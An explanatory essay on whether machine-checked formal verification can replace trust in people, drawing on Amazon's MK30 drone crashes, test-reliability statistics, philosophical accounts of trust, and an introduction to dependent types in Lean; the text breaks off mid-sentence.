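# Trust in hardware and software as predictability, and formal verification as a substitute for trusting people

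## What are testing, specification and machine-checked proof?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a description of a computer system meets a precise statement of what the system must do, with a computer checking the proof. Engineers apply it to programs, chips and vehicle controllers, mostly where a failure could kill someone or reveal a secret. People usually trust other people because they believe in their goodwill. Hardware and software have no goodwill, so engineers base trust in them on predictability. Some argue that a machine-checked proof lets users rely on a system without relying on the people who built it. Judging that argument requires knowing who those people are and what a proof provides that testing cannot.

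### The people behind one flight

A parcel delivery drone will serve as an example. Amazon's MK30 rises on six propellers, cruises at up to 73 miles an hour with up to five pounds of cargo, and drops the parcel from about 13 feet, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. In August, *Amazon expanding drone deliveries to 500 cities* (Gunn, 2026) reported that the company was taking the service to nearly 500 US cities. But the federal rule for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight was still under review on December 3, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

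A customer waiting for a drone delivery relies on many people they have never met. The regulator sets some of the requirements for what the drone must do. For one cargo drone, the Flirtey F4.5, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Airworthiness Criteria* (Federal Register, 2022) require the maker to show by test that a probable equipment failure will not cause a loss of control or let the aircraft leave its permitted area. The company's engineers add more detailed requirements, such as that the propellers must never stop in mid-air. A programmer turns the requirements into source code, and a reviewer reads and approves it. A compiler, which is a program written by other people, translates the source code into machine code, the numeric instructions that a processor executes. The chip's designers decide what each instruction does, and a manufacturer must reproduce their circuits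 in silicon without a flaw. The operator plans the route, installs updates, maintains the sensors and decides whether to fly that day.

In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The first cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet, and the second did the same four minutes later at 183 feet, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Faulty readings from the lidar, a laser rangefinder, had indicated that the drones were on the ground, so the software shut the motors down as it would after a landing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, listed the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", in the record reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. FLYING notes that the final report found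 no rain in the area that day, although early press accounts had blamed rain for confusing the sensors. Such an accident is hard to blame on one person, because somebody wrote the update, somebody approved it, and somebody else had decided that the MK30 could do without a backup sensor that the previous version carried.

### What a test shows

A test runs the real machine in a chosen situation and records the result. Its great strength is that it exercises everything together, including the code, chip, sensors and wind, but it covers only the situation somebody chose. In February 2025, Amazon staff at Pendleton tested the MK30's emergency landing routine by placing a cart in the delivery area and flying a second drone above the first as it hovered. The flight ended in a collision and substantial damage, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). Amazon presumably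 learned something about how the MK30 handles carts and intruding drones, but less about how it handles cranes. That October, two MK30s flew into the same crane boom in Arizona within minutes of each other.

Engineers can easily test more situations by simulating them, and even crude simulations help. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) cites a study in which a low-fidelity simulation could reproduce all but one of the 33 bugs found in a robot's field test. Once tests stop finding faults, engineers need statistics to work out how much confidence the results justify.

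Suppose that the drone fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per hour. The probability of flying n hours without a failure is then e^(−λn). Now find the rate at which such a clean run would be a one-in-twenty fluke:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n failure-free hours is 3/n per hour. If the true rate were higher, a failure-free run that long would happen less than one time in twenty. A thousand failure-free hours therefore support a claim of at most one failure in about 333 hours. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, tabulate the same rule for industrial safety software. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

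Airliners have to be far more reliable than that. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, the most often quoted requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight hours. The figure officially excludes software faults, which they find unreasonable. They estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over thirty years, so the requirement is not excessive. By the 3/n rule, supporting it by testing alone would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

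Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated the expected wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies under test, the wait is 114 years. Drone fleets may get larger than that. Amazon is aiming for 500 million deliveries a year by 2030. If every delivery took the longest round trip within the MK30's 7.5-mile radius, about twelve minutes at cruising speed, the fleet would fly roughly 100 million hours a year. At that rate, it would still need thirty years without a failure to reach three billion hours.

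A regulator may well accept a less strict figure for delivery drones than for airliners, because the drones carry no passengers. The rule also works per delivery. Zipline and Wing, which deliver for Walmart, had together completed more than 2 million deliveries by late 2025. If none had failed, the 95% upper bound would be 1.5 failures per million deliveries. At 500 million deliveries a year, that rate would allow 750 failures annually.

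Having separate teams write three versions of the program and taking the majority result is not a reliable way round the problem, because some inputs are hard and different programmers get the same ones wrong. If each version failed on one input in a million, and the failures were independent, two versions would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli recount an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coinciding failures than independence would predict.

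The 3/n rule also assumes conditions that real machines rarely meet. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, lists them: the inputs in future use must have exactly the same distribution as those in the recorded hours, the chance of failure must not depend on the history of the run, somebody must have noticed every failure, and no hidden factor may affect the results. In one case he describes, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS in any way, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. Similarly, when Amazon took the MK30 to the Arizona desert, it discovered that dust could interfere with the altitude sensors, so failure-free hours in Oregon would have been poor evidence of how the MK30 would perform in Arizona.

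A repair can introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nothing limits how much worse a bad repair can make a program. Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free hours therefore restarts at zero whenever the software changes.

### What a proof shows

The difficulty is greatest for an autonomous system, a machine that chooses its actions without a person approving each one. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) contrasts such a system with a factory robot, which may also work alone, but in surroundings controlled so strictly that engineers can predict all its decisions. An MK30 is autonomous in this sense at least while it scans an unfamiliar street for a clear place to land. Its surroundings vary too much for anyone to test every case, and gathering accident statistics in service would mean flying an unverified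 machine over people's heads.

A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, but only of something stated exactly. The first ingredient is a specification, a precise statement, in a formal language, of what a system must or must not do. "The propellers must never stop in mid-air" is still ordinary English. A formal version might be: at every time t, if the motors are off at t, then the height h(t) is at most 5 centimetres. Without some such statement the word "correct" has no content, since, as Butler and Finelli put it, software is correct or incorrect only with respect to its specification. (Whether the statement captures what people wanted is a separate matter, and a hard one.)

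The other ingredient is a system model, the mathematical description of a program, machine or environment about which the proof speaks. A toy version for the drone needs four rules:

- The drone starts on the ground.
- The program cuts the motors only when the altitude reading is zero or less.
- The reading is never more than 5 centimetres away from the true height.
- A drone whose motors are off does not rise.

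The proof takes a few lines. Before its first take-off the drone is at height zero, which satisfies the specification. Whenever the program cuts the motors, the reading is at most zero, so the true height is at most 5 centimetres. While the motors stay off, the drone cannot rise, so its height stays within the limit. The specification therefore holds at every moment of every flight that obeys the four rules, including flights that no tester would think to try.

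At Pendleton the third rule was false, so a proof like this one would have been valid but would not have kept the drones in the air. Engineers choose what the system model includes. If the Pendleton engineers had included the code that converts laser returns into an altitude, they would have had to prove the third rule instead of assuming it, and the attempt might have failed at the faulty update. Littlewood and Strigini make the more general point that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its environment, never to the product itself in the real world. Bridge builders allow for this gap by making the steel thicker than the calculation requires, but software has no obvious equivalent.

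Real proofs about software run to many thousands of steps, too many for a human reader to check reliably. People and, increasingly, AI systems therefore write them in a proof assistant, software that checks each step. The best known are Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean, Agda and Isabelle. The first three are based on dependent types, which let a type express a property of a program. Trust depends mostly on the proof checker, the small core of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects a finished proof. *Certified Software* (Shao, 2010) describes the ideal product as a package containing an executable program, a specification, and a proof that the program satisfies the specification. The buyer can run the checker on the package without needing to know who wrote the proof or how.

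Interactive proof of this sort is one of several formal methods. In model checking, a tool explores every state that a system model can reach and, if one of them violates the specification, outputs the steps leading to it. Engineers like the method because it needs little human guidance and produces concrete counterexamples, but it works best when the number of states is finite and not too large, and software can easily have an unbounded number. An automatic solver takes a logical formula, typically one stating that some input breaks the specification, and searches for values that make it true. If the solver establishes that no such values exist, the property holds, but on a hard formula it may run for days without reaching an answer. Interactive proof requires much more human work, but it can handle statements far beyond the reach of full automation. The methods also differ in what a sceptical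 outsider must take on trust. Shao complains that many automatic verifiers produce no proof that a third party could check, so anyone who accepts the verdict must trust the whole tool.

The trusted base is everything that the proof does not cover but that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. What it includes depends on the claim. Shao limits it to the consistency of the logic and the soundness of the proof checker, arguing that a theorem about software concerns only a formal description of the machine. That is fair as an account of the theorem. But the customer in the garden wants to know whether the drone will fall, and for that claim the trusted base also includes the real chip, the real sensors and the specification.

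### From intention to the physical world

To be meaningful to that customer, a guarantee has to hold at every step from intention to specification, program, machine code, chip and finally the physical world. Whoever writes the specification makes the first step, and no theorem can confirm that the specification matches the intention. Proof is most useful at the step from specification to program, where it replaces much of the trust the customer would otherwise have to place in the programmer and the reviewer with trust in the proof checker.

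A compiler translates a program's source code into machine code. A proof about the source code applies to the machine code only if the translation preserves the program's meaning, so Shao wants proofs about the machine code itself. Engineers can write these proofs at the source level and translate them to machine code with a compiler that either has been proved correct or produces a proof as it compiles. The proof still assumes that the chip's circuits execute each instruction as the manual describes, and the customer depends on the designers and the factory for that.

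The sensors, the motors, the weather and the operator's decisions are outside the chip. An engineer can write into the system model that an altitude reading is never more than 5 centimetres out, but has to justify that assumption by flying the sensor over wet tarmac and desert dust and measuring the error.

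## Is trusting a machine the same as being able to predict it?

An engineer who has measured how inaccurate a drone's altitude sensor can be has grounds for predicting what the drone will do. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether such a well-founded prediction amounts to trust. The disagreement is partly about what the word "trust" means, but it also affects what a proof could achieve. If trusting a machine only means having good reason to expect certain behaviour from it, a proof can supply much of that reason. But a proof can at best make trust unnecessary if trust always involves somebody's goodwill.

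### Goodwill and betrayal

Most of the modern philosophical debate starts from *Trust and Antitrust*, a 1986 article by the moral philosopher Annette Baier. Baier considers a local shop where somebody has deliberately poisoned the food. Its customers may keep buying because they have nowhere else to go. They may count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners, and on the shopkeeper's wish for profits to keep him careful. For Baier, all of this is reliance. It becomes trust when the customers also count on the shopkeeper's goodwill, meaning that he doesn't want them to come to harm.

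The difference between trust and prediction shows when something goes wrong. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier writes, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them, since they had counted only on his habits. This applies even more to a delivery drone. A customer may be furious about a smashed parcel, but the drone hasn't betrayed her, because it never had an attitude towards her that could turn out to be insincere.

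Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*). Her wording allows for trust in an artificial agent with a will of its own. Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that people can rely on AI systems but not trust them, because the systems have no feelings towards their users and nobody can hold them responsible. Ryan also worried that talk of trusting AI draws attention away from the companies that should be accountable for it.

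Goodwill may be too strong a requirement even for people. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor purely for her professionalism, and Nguyen reports in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that most theorists have since given up Baier's emphasis on goodwill. Some replace it with responsiveness, which means that a trustworthy person treats others' reliance on her as a reason to act. Katherine Hawley replaces it with commitment, so that trusting someone means believing she has made a commitment and relying on her to keep it. A drone cannot make commitments or treat people's reliance on it as a reason to act, so it fails these conditions too.

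In her 1992 article "Trusting People", which ELCA's *The Moral Weight of Trust* discusses, Baier observed that only someone with limited knowledge of others, and usually even less control over them, can trust them. An omniscient and otherwise omnipotent God would therefore be unable to trust. By the same reasoning, the more a proof establishes about a drone, the less occasion its owner has to trust anything. Baier's view is therefore compatible with the claim that proof can substitute for trust, but it rules out describing the result as trust in the drone.

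### Expectation and dependence

Social scientists often define trust without mentioning motives. *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) quotes a 1988 passage in which Diego Gambetta equates trusting someone with thinking it probable enough that he will do something helpful, or at least harmless, to make cooperation worth considering. The probability is subjective, meaning it measures the truster's own confidence. According to the fuller definition on MeatballWiki, she has this confidence before she can monitor what the other person does.

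How probable is "enough" depends on the stakes. Suppose a drone delivery saves a customer $5 worth of trouble if it goes well, and costs her $5,000 for a broken greenhouse if it goes badly. If p is the probability that it goes well, she gains on average when

5p > 5,000(1 − p), which means p > 5,000/5,005, or about 99.9%.

The economist Oliver Williamson concluded that if trust is only a calculation like this one, the word adds nothing and social scientists should drop it. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that this would follow, but they deny that trust is only a calculation. In their example, a father is worried about the boy accompanying his daughter. He asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing rather than the probability that the boy will attack her, because any estimate would rest on such facts. They also point out that doubts about someone's competence call for different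 precautions from doubts about his willingness.

The same complaint applies to a machine's bare failure rate, even though a machine is neither willing nor unwilling. Two drone fleets could each lose one flight in a million for different reasons. In one, motors wear out at random, so the losses are scattered and a spare motor on each drone would prevent most of them. In the other, every drone has the same faulty update, and they all come down on the first day that conditions trigger the fault, much as two MK30s came down four minutes apart at Pendleton. A customer who knew only the failure rate could not tell which fleet was flying over her house or what would make it safer.

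Engineers who write security standards also tend to define trust by expectation. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, says its technology assures that computers will start up and operate predictably. Its glossary, reproduced in a handbook section titled *Trust*, defines trust as expecting a device to act in a certain way when used for a given purpose. According to openEuler's *Trusted Computing*, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC gave a stricter definition in 1999, in which the components of a trusted computer are predictable under any conditions and resist viruses. None of these definitions requires the purpose to be good.

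Security engineers also call a part "trusted" if its failure can break the security of the whole system, whether or not anyone has confidence in it. If everybody's accounts depend on a password checker that an intern wrote in an afternoon, the checker is trusted. The extreme case is what the Trusted Computing Group's glossary calls a root of trust, a part that has to behave as expected because nothing else could detect its misbehaviour. The trusted base of a proof gets its name from this usage, and engineers want it to be as small as possible because a fault in it can undermine the proof.

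In *Putting Trust in Security Engineering*, the computer scientist Fred Schneider writes that to trust a component is to believe it will behave as expected despite attacks or failures. This belief usually rests on assumptions, and an attacker who can make one of them false has a way to compromise the component.

Bruce Schneier, who also writes about computer security, divides trust by scale. In *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2024) distinguishes interpersonal trust, the older kind, between people who know each other, from social trust, which rests on mechanisms that enforce reliability and predictability. He does not know the pilot who flies his plane, for example, but he trusts the airline to provide one who is trained and rested. He argues that because one word covers both kinds, people mistake companies for friends when they are services. A later column with the same title (Schneier, 2025) adds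 that either kind can get a package delivered, but only trust based mainly on laws and technologies can scale to a company like FedEx. A proof would be another such technology. Social trust still depends on people, though, including those who write the rules on pilots' rest and those who inspect the airline.

### An unquestioning attitude

Nguyen argues that people can trust objects, not just rely on them. A novice climber who keeps tugging at the rope relies on it as much as an expert does, but she does not yet trust it. The expert has stopped thinking about the rope and can think about the climb. On Nguyen's account, to trust something to do a job is to take an unquestioning attitude toward it, which means being disposed both to accept that it will do the job and to turn aside questions about whether it will. Someone can take this attitude after having asked those questions, and strong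 enough evidence can still reopen them.

Nguyen's best evidence that this attitude differs from prediction is his own car accident. Another driver lost control on a narrow country road and hit him head-on. Afterwards he relied on other drivers exactly as much as before, and his opinion of the average driver's goodwill had not changed, but he could no longer stop worrying about them. He also cites people who felt betrayed by the ground after an earthquake. Nguyen argues that even if this is a metaphor, it needs explaining, and that his account explains it. People make the ground, their hands or their memory part of how they act, and react sharply when one of these fails.

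Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t*, argues that people really trust inanimate objects. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, describes a basic trust in objects, surroundings and people that comes before any ability to form justified beliefs.

All this describes a state of mind, which a person can be in for bad reasons. Alon Jacovi and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust. A user trusts an AI system to keep an explicit or implied contract, such as not leaking her data, and her trust is warranted only if the system's actual ability to keep the contract causes that trust. For example, two customers might trust a drone equally, one because an independent expert has checked a proof and the other because she liked the advertisement. If the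 drone were defective, the expert might have found that the proof failed, but the second customer would have liked the advertisement just as much.

A proof can contribute only to warranted trust. Whether the customer actually stops worrying is a matter for psychologists, and perhaps for advertisers.

### Four cases

Suppose that having good reason to trust a machine just means being able to predict it. A lift fits this definition, since it predictably goes to the floor the passenger selects and nobody is harmed. Baier would say that the passenger merely relies on the lift rather than trusting it, but that distinction doesn't change how the lift moves.

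A land mine is predictable and harmful. It explodes when somebody steps on it, so it behaves as expected for its purpose, and the soldier who laid it could call it trusted in the Trusted Computing Group's sense. A villager can predict it just as well and keeps away for that reason. Gambetta's definition handles this case better because it requires the behaviour to be at least harmless to the person doing the trusting. Trust therefore requires both prediction and behaviour that stays within limits the trusting person accepts, and those limits are different for the soldier and the villager.

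Good intentions do not help much when the behaviour is erratic. Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting. She writes that he has acted in an untrustworthy way as a babysitter, however great his goodwill, because he has taken on more than the parents entrusted to him. She analyses trust as a three-way relation in which one person trusts another with something she values and leaves him some discretion over how to look after it. Her later lecture *Trust* adds a belief in the other person's competence. A drone has no goodwill, but it does have discretion, since it chooses a clear spot for the parcel without asking anyone. The customer needs to know where that discretion ends, and she cannot learn this from the goodwill of the people at Amazon, who presumably did not want their drones to fall at Pendleton.

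Hidden triggers cause the most trouble for the equation. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and switched on the full emission controls only while the test lasted, as US regulators revealed in 2015. The cars were perfectly regular. Any tester could have predicted the next laboratory result from the last hundred, and would have been wrong about every ordinary drive. The people who knew about the software could predict both. Predictability therefore depends on what the predictor knows, and a hidden trigger gives its author an advantage over everybody else. (A trigger can also sit in a compiler or a chip, where a reader of the program would not find it.)

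Test statistics give little protection here, because the 3/n rule assumes that future inputs will have the same distribution as past ones, and someone who knows the trigger can choose the future inputs. Fred Schneider's phrase "despite attacks or failures" covers this case, but only if the user has reason to believe something about untested inputs.

Trust can still be equated with predictability if the prediction is about the limits of a machine's behavior. A user has good reason to trust a machine when she has good reason to expect that everything it does, including what nobody has yet seen it do, will stay within limits she accepts. She doesn't need to predict each action, but she needs much more than an extrapolation from a good record.

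### Determinism, prediction and a proved bound

Determinism does not make computers easy to predict, though people sometimes give it as a reason to trust them. A deterministic computer always behaves the same way given the same starting state and inputs, but Good (1988), in *Predicting Computer Behavior*, points out that changing a single bit can send a digital system down a radically different path. A bridge that carries 100 tonnes will also carry 99, and engineers in many fields rely on this continuity to build in a safety margin. Programmers have no such margin, because two nearly identical states may quickly lead to completely different ones.

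Good also imagined a machine with only five observable bits and wrote down their values at seven successive moments. The table has 35 entries, each 0 or 1, so there are 2^35 ways to fill it in, more than 34 billion. If the machine is deterministic and receives no outside input, it has only one run for each starting state, so only 32 runs are possible. Those conditions don't make the count manageable for a real computer. Good's example has 2^37 bits of memory and therefore 2^(2^37) starting states.

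Nobody can predict a chess engine move by move. It looks ahead through possible continuations, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best prospects. Anyone who could foresee all its moves could play as well as it does. An engine that runs on a single processor core and searches to a fixed depth is deterministic, but even its programmers cannot say what it will play in a new position without running it or doing the same work themselves.

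They can nevertheless prove that it will never make an illegal move. Suppose that the program first lists the legal moves in the current position, and that the search then picks one item from the list. For any position x, write L(x) for the list. The proof has to establish that

- every move in L(x) is legal in position x, and
- whatever the search does, the move that the program outputs is an item of L(x).

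Every output is therefore legal. The proof does not depend on how the search chooses, so the programmers can replace the search with a better one without redoing the first half of the proof. The proof also doesn't require the engine to be deterministic. An engine that runs on many cores may play different moves in the same position, because small differences in timing affect the search, but every move it plays comes from the list.

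As with the chess engine, the owner of a drone that picks its own landing spot does not need to know which patch of lawn it will choose, as long as every patch it could choose is clear.

A bound can also hold for a useless machine. A game-playing program that always picks the first legal move on its list never breaks the rules, but it plays badly. A drone that never takes off will never stop its propellers in mid-air, so anyone who also wants it to deliver parcels has to state that as a separate requirement.

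Good wrote the general form of such a bound as an equation. Let M be a function that gives the complete behaviour of the machine from any starting state s and time t over n steps. Let A be an acceptance test, a function that returns T (true) for an acceptable behaviour and F (false) for an unacceptable one. The machine is acceptable if

A(M(s, t, n)) = T for all behaviours.

In the terms used so far, M is the system model and the equation expresses the specification. Good requires A to return a verdict on every possible behaviour and to reject every harmful one, though it may also reject some harmless ones. He also requires M to describe the whole run with its timing, because a description of the final state alone can leave out the harm. He mentions a cancer patient killed when a computer ordered a lethal dose from a radiation machine. Even if the program switched the radiation off when it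 stopped, the patient had already received the lethal dose.

An obvious way to establish the equation is to try every case. Good calculates how long this would take for an adder, a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers. There are 2^64 pairs of inputs, so at ten million additions a second the test would take more than 58,000 years. If someone had built the circuit to give a wrong answer for one secret pair, testers would be very unlikely to find it in their lifetimes.

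He suggests testing small hardware components exhaustively and then using mathematics to deduce what the assembled hardware does. An adder is simple enough to show how this works. Adding by hand goes column by column from the right, with a carry passing to the next column. A circuit for one column takes two bits a and b and an incoming carry c, and produces a sum bit s and an outgoing carry d. It is correct if

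a + b + c = s + 2d.

Three input bits have only eight combinations, so an engineer can try them all. Now connect the columns so that each outgoing carry feeds the next column, with no carry into the first. After k columns, let A and B be the numbers that the first k bits of each input represent, S the number that the sum bits represent, and c the carry into the next column. The claim is that

A + B = S + 2^k · c.

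With no columns at all, both sides are zero. Suppose the claim holds for k columns, and add another column with input bits a and b. The left side grows by 2^k(a + b). By the one-column rule, the right side becomes

S + 2^k(a + b + c) = S + 2^k(s + 2d) = (S + 2^k · s) + 2^(k+1) · d,

which is the same claim for k + 1 columns. The claim therefore holds for 32 columns, and for any other number. Eight tests and a few lines of algebra have replaced 58,000 years of testing.

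For a plain chain of columns, this proof rules out a secret pair that produces a wrong answer. A circuit that gave a wrong answer for one pair would need either a faulty column, which one of the eight tests would catch, or extra wiring. A circuit with extra wiring would not be a plain chain of columns, so the algebra would not apply to it. But the proof does not help if the manufacturer added the wiring and left it out of the description.

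### The argument for leaving people out

The argument that a machine-checked proof can replace trust in people depends on six premises. The list below gives each premise and, in italics, the question that tests it.

1. A user has good reason to trust a machine if she has good reason to expect that everything it does will stay within limits she accepts. *Is trusting a machine the same as being able to predict it?*
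2. A specification can state those limits exactly. *Who decides whether the specification is right?*
3. People or AI systems can prove that a system model of the machine meets the specification in every case. *How do dependent types let a computer check that a program is correct? What can be proved when part of the system is a neural network?*
4. The proof checker accepts only valid proofs. *What if the proof checker is wrong?*
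5. The physical machine behaves as the system model describes. *How are dependent types used to verify drones, robots and vehicles? What if the compiler or the chip does not behave as the proof assumes?*
6. The user can have good reason to believe all this about her own machine without relying on any person. *Does formal verification remove humans from the question of trust?*

If all six premises are true, she can have good reason to trust the machine without relying on anyone. The premises can also be tested together: *Do verified systems fail less often, and what do the proofs cost?* If a verified machine breaks its specification in use, either its proof was invalid or the real machine did not behave as the system model described.

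The claim about not relying on any person carries most of the weight, and it is easy to overlook. Suppose that a drone's specification is right, its proof valid and its chip faultless. The drone will then behave. But a customer who cannot read a specification still has only an expert's word for it, so she has swapped trust in the programmer for trust in the expert. Running the proof checker herself would help a little, and Fred Schneider notes that the time this takes grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. She could also have several organisations that compete with one another run it and compare the results. (Some critics hold that belief in proofs is itself a social matter, even among mathematicians.)

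A more modest version of the argument concludes only that the user relies on fewer people, or on people whose work is easier to check. This conclusion can hold even if the premises are partly wrong. If one user in a thousand can read the specification and complain in public, the other 999 are better off than they would be with an unreadable program from a brand that seems friendly.

### Trust in the makers

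One objection is that trusting a machine really means trusting its makers. Schneier (2013), in *Trust in IT*, quotes an article arguing that other people build almost everything we use, so to stay sane we must trust those who designed and manufactured it. Sanford Goldberg made a philosophical version of this argument in 2017, which Nguyen discusses. An owner may feel betrayed when an iPhone fails, but on Goldberg's view the feeling is really directed at the company, because people are willing to hold designers to account for what they make. If he is right, a proof about the phone would not address the owner's trust in the company, which is the trust that matters.

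Nguyen replies to Goldberg with the example of an old climbing rope. The climber has to decide whether the rope will hold after years of falls and sunlight, and the manufacturer's intentions are of little use to her. He adds that the makers of some machine-learning systems do not understand how their products work, so faith in their good intentions would not settle what those products will do. The example is a good reply to Goldberg, but it is awkward for advocates of formal verification, because a drone also ages and a proof about its code does not cover a scratched lens.

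The objection is weaker than it looks because it conflates the customer's relationship with the company and her reliance on the drone. After a crash, she can blame the company, demand compensation and feel betrayed, and a proof would change none of that. But before the flight, she needs evidence about what the drone will do. Fred Schneider distinguishes evidence based on faith in a company's reputation from evidence produced by analysis, such as testing or a proof. He considers reputation weak evidence because it has so little to do with the product itself. A valid proof remains valid even if a dishonest company publishes it. The company could also choose a specification that omits whatever it would rather not discuss, such as what the drone's camera records, but a buyer can at least read the specification and notice what is missing.

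Trusting a machine still involves some trust in its makers. Schneider stresses that analysis and security mechanisms replace trust in one thing with trust in another. An engineer can protect a program from others on the same computer by running it in a separate process, but she must then trust the operating system to keep the processes apart. She can isolate the operating system in turn by running it on a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. The hypervisor is smaller than the operating system and so should be easier to understand, but the people who wrote it made assumptions about which channels between programs needed closing. The Spectre attack exploited one such channel. Processors save time by executing some instructions before it is clear whether they are needed, and undo the results if they are not. Engineers had assumed that programs could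 learn nothing from the undone work, but it left traces in the processor's cache, which an attacker could use to read secrets by carefully timing memory accesses.

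## How do dependent types let a computer check that a program is correct?

Replacing trust in people with formal verification requires someone to prove that a model of the system meets its specification in every case, and a computer to check the proof. Compilers for many languages already do a limited version of this check. Before a program runs, they confirm that each value has the right type for the place where it appears, and they refuse to translate a program that fails. Dependent types extend this check to nearly any property of a program that can be stated mathematically.

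### Types that mention values

A type is a class of values that a program may use in the same ways. In Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, the type `Nat` contains the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `Bool` contains only true and false. The notation `x : A` means that `x` has type `A`, and `A → B` is the type of functions that take a value of type `A` and return a value of type `B`. Passing `true` to a function of type `Nat → Nat` is an error. The type checker, the part of the compiler that compares types, finds the error without running the program, so the check covers every possible run.

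Ordinary types are too imprecise to express most specifications. For example, a drone's program might store the points the drone has to fly through, in order, as a list of waypoints. The type `List Waypoint` contains every such list, including the empty one. A function that returns the first waypoint has nothing to return if the list is empty, and in many languages the program then crashes, possibly while the drone is flying.

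A dependent type can rule this out by mentioning the length. `Vec A n` is the type of lists that contain exactly n elements of type A:

```
inductive Vec (A : Type) : Nat → Type where
  | nil : Vec A 0
  | cons {n : Nat} : A → Vec A n → Vec A (n + 1)
```

The first line introduces a type `Vec A n` for every type A and natural number n. The other two lines give the only ways to build a list. `nil` is the empty list, of length 0, and `cons` adds an element to the front of a list of length n to make a list of length n + 1. The curly brackets mean that Lean works out n automatically. The Lean textbook *Functional Programming in Lean* (Christiansen, 2023) points out that supplying an empty list where the program needs three elements is now an ordinary type error, although 0 and 3 are not themselves types.

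The "first element" function can now refuse empty lists:

```
def first {A : Type} {n : Nat} : Vec A (n + 1) → A
  | .cons x _ => x
```

The input to `first` has length n + 1, which is never 0. The second line covers lists that `cons` built from an element x and a remaining list, and returns x. The type checker accepts the definition without a line for `nil` because `nil` has length 0. A programmer who has a list of unknown length must test that it isn't empty before she can call `first`.

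Joining two lists is a little harder. If the first has length n and the second has length m, the result should have length n + m. The function needs two rules:

append nil ys = ys

append (cons x xs) ys = cons x (append xs ys)

The type checker compares lengths in each rule. In the first rule, the result should have length 0 + m, and ys has length m. In the second, let k be the length of xs. The result should have length (k + 1) + m, and the right-hand side has length (k + m) + 1. The lengths match in both rules if the language defines addition by 0 + m = m and (k + 1) + m = (k + m) + 1. If a programmer forgot the `cons x` in the second rule, the result would be one element short, and the type checker would reject the program without anyone having to think of a test case.

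The type checker would still accept an `append` that shuffled the elements, since the type only specifies the length. But checking length is still useful, because Lean's ordinary function for pairing up two lists silently ignores whatever is left over in the longer one. The textbook pairs the heights of Oregon's five highest peaks with those of Denmark's three highest and gets three pairs, with no warning that two Oregon peaks were dropped. If a drone's waypoints were paired this way with a shorter list of altitudes, the drone would lose the end of its route. With `Vec`, the pairing function can require two lists of the same length n, and a program that might pass it unequal lists does not compile.

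### Π and Σ

Two constructions produce most of the dependent types that people use. The first is the dependent function type. Consider a function `zeros` that takes a number n and returns a list of n zeros. Its output has type `Vec Nat 0` for input 0, `Vec Nat 1` for input 1, and so on, so no single type B makes `Nat → B` an accurate description. Its type is

Π(n : Nat). Vec Nat n.

In general, let B(a) be a type for each a in A. Then Π(a : A). B(a) is the type of functions f for which f(a) has type B(a) for every a in A. If B(a) is the same type B for every a, then Π(a : A). B(a) is the ordinary function type A → B.

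The second construction is the dependent pair. Σ(a : A). B(a) is the type of pairs (a, b) in which a has type A and b has type B(a). A drone that receives its waypoints by radio cannot know in advance how many there will be, so the receiving function returns a value of type

Σ(n : Nat). Vec Waypoint n,

which is a number together with a list of exactly that length.

The Greek letters stand for "product" and "sum" because the number of dependent functions is a product and the number of dependent pairs is a sum. For example, let n be 0, 1 or 2, and let B(n) be the type of lists of n bits, so that B(0), B(1) and B(2) have 1, 2 and 4 elements. A dependent function assigns a list of n bits to each n, so there are 1 × 2 × 4 = 8 such functions. A dependent pair consists of one n and one list of n bits, so there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 such pairs.

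### Statements as types

So far the types have only described data. A type checker can also check proofs if we treat each statement as a type whose elements are its proofs. The type 12 ≤ 20 has an element because the statement has a proof, whereas 25 ≤ 20 is a type with no elements. Proving a statement means writing a program of that type, so when p is a statement, h : p means that h is a proof of p.

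Annenkov (2017), in *Adventures in Formalisation*, tabulates how the parts of logic match up with types. His main entries are these, with the third column spelling out what a proof contains:

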